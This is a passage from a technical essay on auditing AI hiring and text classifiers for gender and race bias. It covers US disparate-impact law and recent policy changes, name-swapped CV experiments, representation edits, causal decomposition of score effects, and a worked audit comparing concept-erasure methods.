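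Disparate impact also differs from the statistical definition. A model can encode gender perfectly and still select women and men at equal rates, and the four-fifths rule allows gaps that a probe would detect. A plaintiff can answer the employer's defence by identifying another practice that works as well and has less unequal results, a step that none of the four definitions includes. An auditor can add it by comparing edits that preserve the same job-related information and checking which leaves the smallest gap in selection rates.

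Some remedies carry legal risk. MUtE and MiMiC change women's and men's representations differently, and the path-based correction may require an applicant's gender as an input. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. That ban could cover these remedies if a court treated a model's score as an employment test score, so an edit that applies the same formula to everyone is easier to defend.

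### US law since April 2025

Disparate impact has lost most of its support from the federal government. The doctrine dates to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later codified it (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to deprioritize its enforcement (Federal Register, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, 2025). The order's stated reason is that such liability all but requires employers to consider race and engage in racial balancing.

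On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs have to show that the specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal outcomes. In the path-based view, the looser standard for employers lengthens the list of permitted variables. Plaintiffs face a stricter standard and have to make a causal claim that selection rates alone cannot support.

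Justice Department lawyers object that the EEOC does not treat disparate impact as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", according to an extract in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). On their reading, a gap between groups matters only as evidence of unequal treatment. Without a causal graph, such a gap is weak evidence of unequal treatment.

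The EEOC has meanwhile moved to drop some of its own rules:

- In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category, according to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. These reports cover employees and not applicants, so they never contained selection rates, but they did make large imbalances visible.
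- In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal history, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.
- It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

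Employers still face disparate-impact claims. The June opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. (The executive order does tell the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides such state laws.)

State, city and European rules do not all use the same test. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools that compares selection rates between groups. For the hospital that interviews only surgeons, such an audit would report the ratio of 0.25 but not its cause. Colorado's AI act, as first passed in 2024, covered both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful differential impact. The EU AI Act, as adopted that year, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to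 lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, it also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. Without such data, an auditor cannot measure leakage or compare groups.

An auditor of a hiring model should report selection rates and paired results side by side, and list the variables that the employer considers justified.

### Name-swapped CVs and an internal edit

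Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran a paired test of this kind. They gave each of 111 real information technology CVs names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked language models whether to interview the person. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. They measured the gap as the difference in interview rates between two versions of the same CVs.

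With simple prompts, the racial gap was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's or General Motors' careers pages. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, gaps reached 12 points, and the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. With Meta's description, three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, and they persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description.

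The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the name changed the decision on 63 CVs, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The model rejected "Todd Baker" partly because his CV had an outdated format. With the same CV, it recommended "Tamika Williams" for an interview despite noting a similar weakness.

The simple and realistic prompts gave different results partly because the models' acceptance rates differed. With simple prompts, the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants. A model that accepts 95% of applicants can have a gap of at most 10 points between two equally large groups, even if everyone it rejects belongs to one group. Mistral's interview rate fell from 87% to 40% with the realistic prompt, which made a much larger gap possible.

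Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' representations. For each layer they found a direction u, of length one, that separates the two groups in a set of artificial scenarios, and the midpoint b between the groups' average positions along it. The edit moves every representation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

If one group's average position is 4 and the other's is 2, the edit moves everyone to 3. With this edit applied for race and gender in every layer and at every position in the text, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and typically below 1 point, although the directions did not come from CVs.

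Karvonen and Marks also tested college as a proxy for race. They removed the applicants' names and added a line about membership in the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the same edit removed most of the difference. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region, but they argue that race is involved because directions derived from separate data on race reduced the gap.

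This audit applies the paired-input definition to decisions, changing only the names and pronouns (or the college). It does not test whether race or gender is still recoverable from the representations, and the edit's formula suggests that it could be. To find u, Karvonen and Marks divide the difference between the group averages by the spread of each coordinate, so u points in a different direction from the original difference. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 2) and the spreads are 1 and 2. Then u points along (2, 1), and moving every representation to the midpoint along u leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8) between the averages. A linear probe can use that difference, so the edit does not guarantee even linear guardedness.

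The paired test can also miss side effects that change both versions of a CV equally. The table shows the edit's effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on interview rates with realistic prompts:

| Model | Change in MMLU score, points | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
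| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. This cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. If the edit closed a 12-point racial gap by raising the rate for the less favoured half of the applicants, the average would rise by 6 points. Closing an equal gender gap in the same way would add about 6 more, for a total of about 12. The edit probably also raised interview rates for all groups.

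Karvonen and Marks did not vary addresses, and their prompts typically lacked detailed job descriptions. Every CV appears in both versions, so the two groups have identical qualifications. The audit therefore cannot show how selection rates would differ among real applicants, which is the issue in a disparate-impact case.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

Yu and colleagues built a dataset that covers some of what a name swap leaves out. They generated 60,884 artificial CVs for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education and experience vary with gender and race roughly as they do among American workers. Language models and image-reading models scored each CV from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues then split the effect of gender or race on the score into three parts:

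total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

If an attribute's direct effect on a score is +3 points, its effect through qualifications (education and years of experience) is −2, and its effect through proxies (name and address) is −1, the total is zero and comparing average scores shows no difference. In 6 of the study's 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and attribute, a direct and an indirect effect cancelled in this way. In another 6, the attribute affected scores only through qualifications, which an employer might be able to defend. In 53, it affected scores through both qualifications and proxies.

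Yu and colleagues also report a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations where the CV did not state gender or race, and conclude that models infer these attributes from names or education. But a model that sees only the CV can respond to gender only through something in the CV. If it infers gender from a name, the effect runs through the name and belongs with the proxies. This effect may be counted as "direct" because they merge variables with many values into broader groups, and a group of names reveals less about gender than the name itself. Part of the "direct" effect could also run through details of education, which they count as a legitimate qualification. The 49 cases are evidence that the measured qualifications and proxies do not account for the whole effect, but not that the models discriminate directly.

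The address in this dataset is only a US state, a crude substitute for a neighbourhood. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their division into qualifications and proxies is one of several plausible ones, and that they have not yet tested the method on models with a known bias.

### Predictions or representations?

Kumar and colleagues suggest constraining and auditing a classifier's predictions instead of its representations. This is right for a finished system with one use, because the law applies to decisions, and a gender coordinate that no part of the system uses doesn't cause unequal treatment of an applicant. Auditing predictions also avoids having to interpret probes on correlated data, which is hard.

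The strongest objection to judging removal by a model's predictions is that they depend on circumstances that can change after the audit. Suppose a model scores one version of a CV at 0.9 and the other at 0.7. An employer who interviews everyone above 0.5 would accept both versions, but raising the threshold to 0.8 would exclude the second. Karvonen and Marks's simple prompts did not reveal gaps that appeared when the models became more selective. An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing scores as well as decisions and repeating the test with the prompts and thresholds the employer will use.

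When other people will train new classifiers on the representations, there is no final prediction to audit, so the auditor has to test the representations directly.

### Does the model use the concept?

Leakage does not show whether a model uses a concept. The causal-feature view comes closer, but the auditor has to apply its question to the model's output as well as to the representation. *LIBERTy* defines the average effect of changing a concept from c to c′ as

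E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where f(X) is the model's output for the text X. An auditor should report effects on individual texts as well, because opposite effects can cancel in the average.

The simplest method is to change the text and run the model again. To find where in the network the concept matters, a researcher has to edit a representation and run the remaining layers on the result. Not every eraser allows this. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from the original, in which case it does not fit back into the network. Switching the concept's value is usually more informative than removing the concept, as long as the new vector resembles natural ones.

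One objection to this approach is that its answer depends on the choice of counterfactual and context. *LIBERTy* found that GPT-4o and some other language models responded very little to changes in demographic concepts, perhaps because of training against bias. Yet GPT-4o was among the models in which Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and measures differ, but it would have been wrong to conclude from *LIBERTy* that GPT-4o does not use race. A report of no effect should therefore specify the texts and prompts tested. A positive finding needs less support, because if a deterministic model gives different outputs for two texts that differ only in the name, the name caused the difference.

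### When the correlation changes

Suppose a classifier guesses professions from vague biographies. Using only the text without gender words, it can be right 70% of the time. Guessing from gender alone is right 80% of the time in the training data, but would be right only 50% of the time if women and men became equally likely to be surgeons. The paired-input definition fits this problem. The pairs should differ only in gender words, because the link between gender and profession may change. A classifier that treats both versions of a biography alike cannot rely on those words.

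The case against invariance is that it lowers accuracy when the correlation stays the same. In this example, guessing from gender is better than using the rest of the text as long as that guess is right more than 70% of the time. Invariance is therefore worth adopting if the correlation may weaken a lot. For a concept such as the hospital where someone took an X-ray, a large shift is almost certain when the model moves to a new hospital.

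Adding counterfactual examples does not ensure that a model passes the paired test. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* shows that a naive use of this standard technique can fail requirements that apply to each individual. A classifier that always answers "nurse" passes the paired test, so the auditor should also measure accuracy on data where gender and profession are correlated to different degrees, including not at all, and report the worst result for any combination of the two.

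### An audit statement for the 100 biographies

The statement below compares deleting the gender coordinate with applying LEACE on the constructed biographies. It assumes that gender influences profession, that the two share no common cause, and that names and pronouns depend only on gender. The main paired test changes names and pronouns and holds everything else fixed, including profession. Profession is also the label to keep.

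One of the two gender probes is linear and trained with a convex loss. The other is a lookup table that stores the best guess for each value of the representation, so no predictor can do better. Always guessing the same gender is right 50% of the time.

| Measure | Gender coordinate deleted | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy, linear probe | 80% | 50% |
| Gender accuracy, lookup table | 80% | 100% |
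| Gender accuracy from the profession label alone | 80% | 80% |
| Information about gender beyond what profession reveals | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Loss of accuracy on profession | 0 points | 0 points |
| People whose representation changes, profession fixed | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| People whose representation changes, profession free to follow gender | 60 to 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Deleting the coordinate is enough for a firm that wants its profession classifier to ignore names and pronouns, but not for one that wants to hide gender from its customers, who could still identify the gender of 80 of the 100 people. LEACE is not enough for either purpose, although it would look like the better edit to an auditor who used only the linear probe. Neither edit settles whether an employer may prefer surgeons, because both leave profession fully recoverable.

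Profession is the only control concept here because the representation has two coordinates. For real biographies, the auditor should name the concepts most closely correlated with gender as controls, since unrelated controls make an edit look less harmful than it is. The statement should also give the sampling error. An accuracy of 80% on 100 test biographies has a 95% margin of about ±8 points, so the true leak could be slightly larger than profession's even if the measured leak is not.

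Someone who believes templates produced the correlation can replace "60 to 100" in the last row with 0 and keep the other figures.
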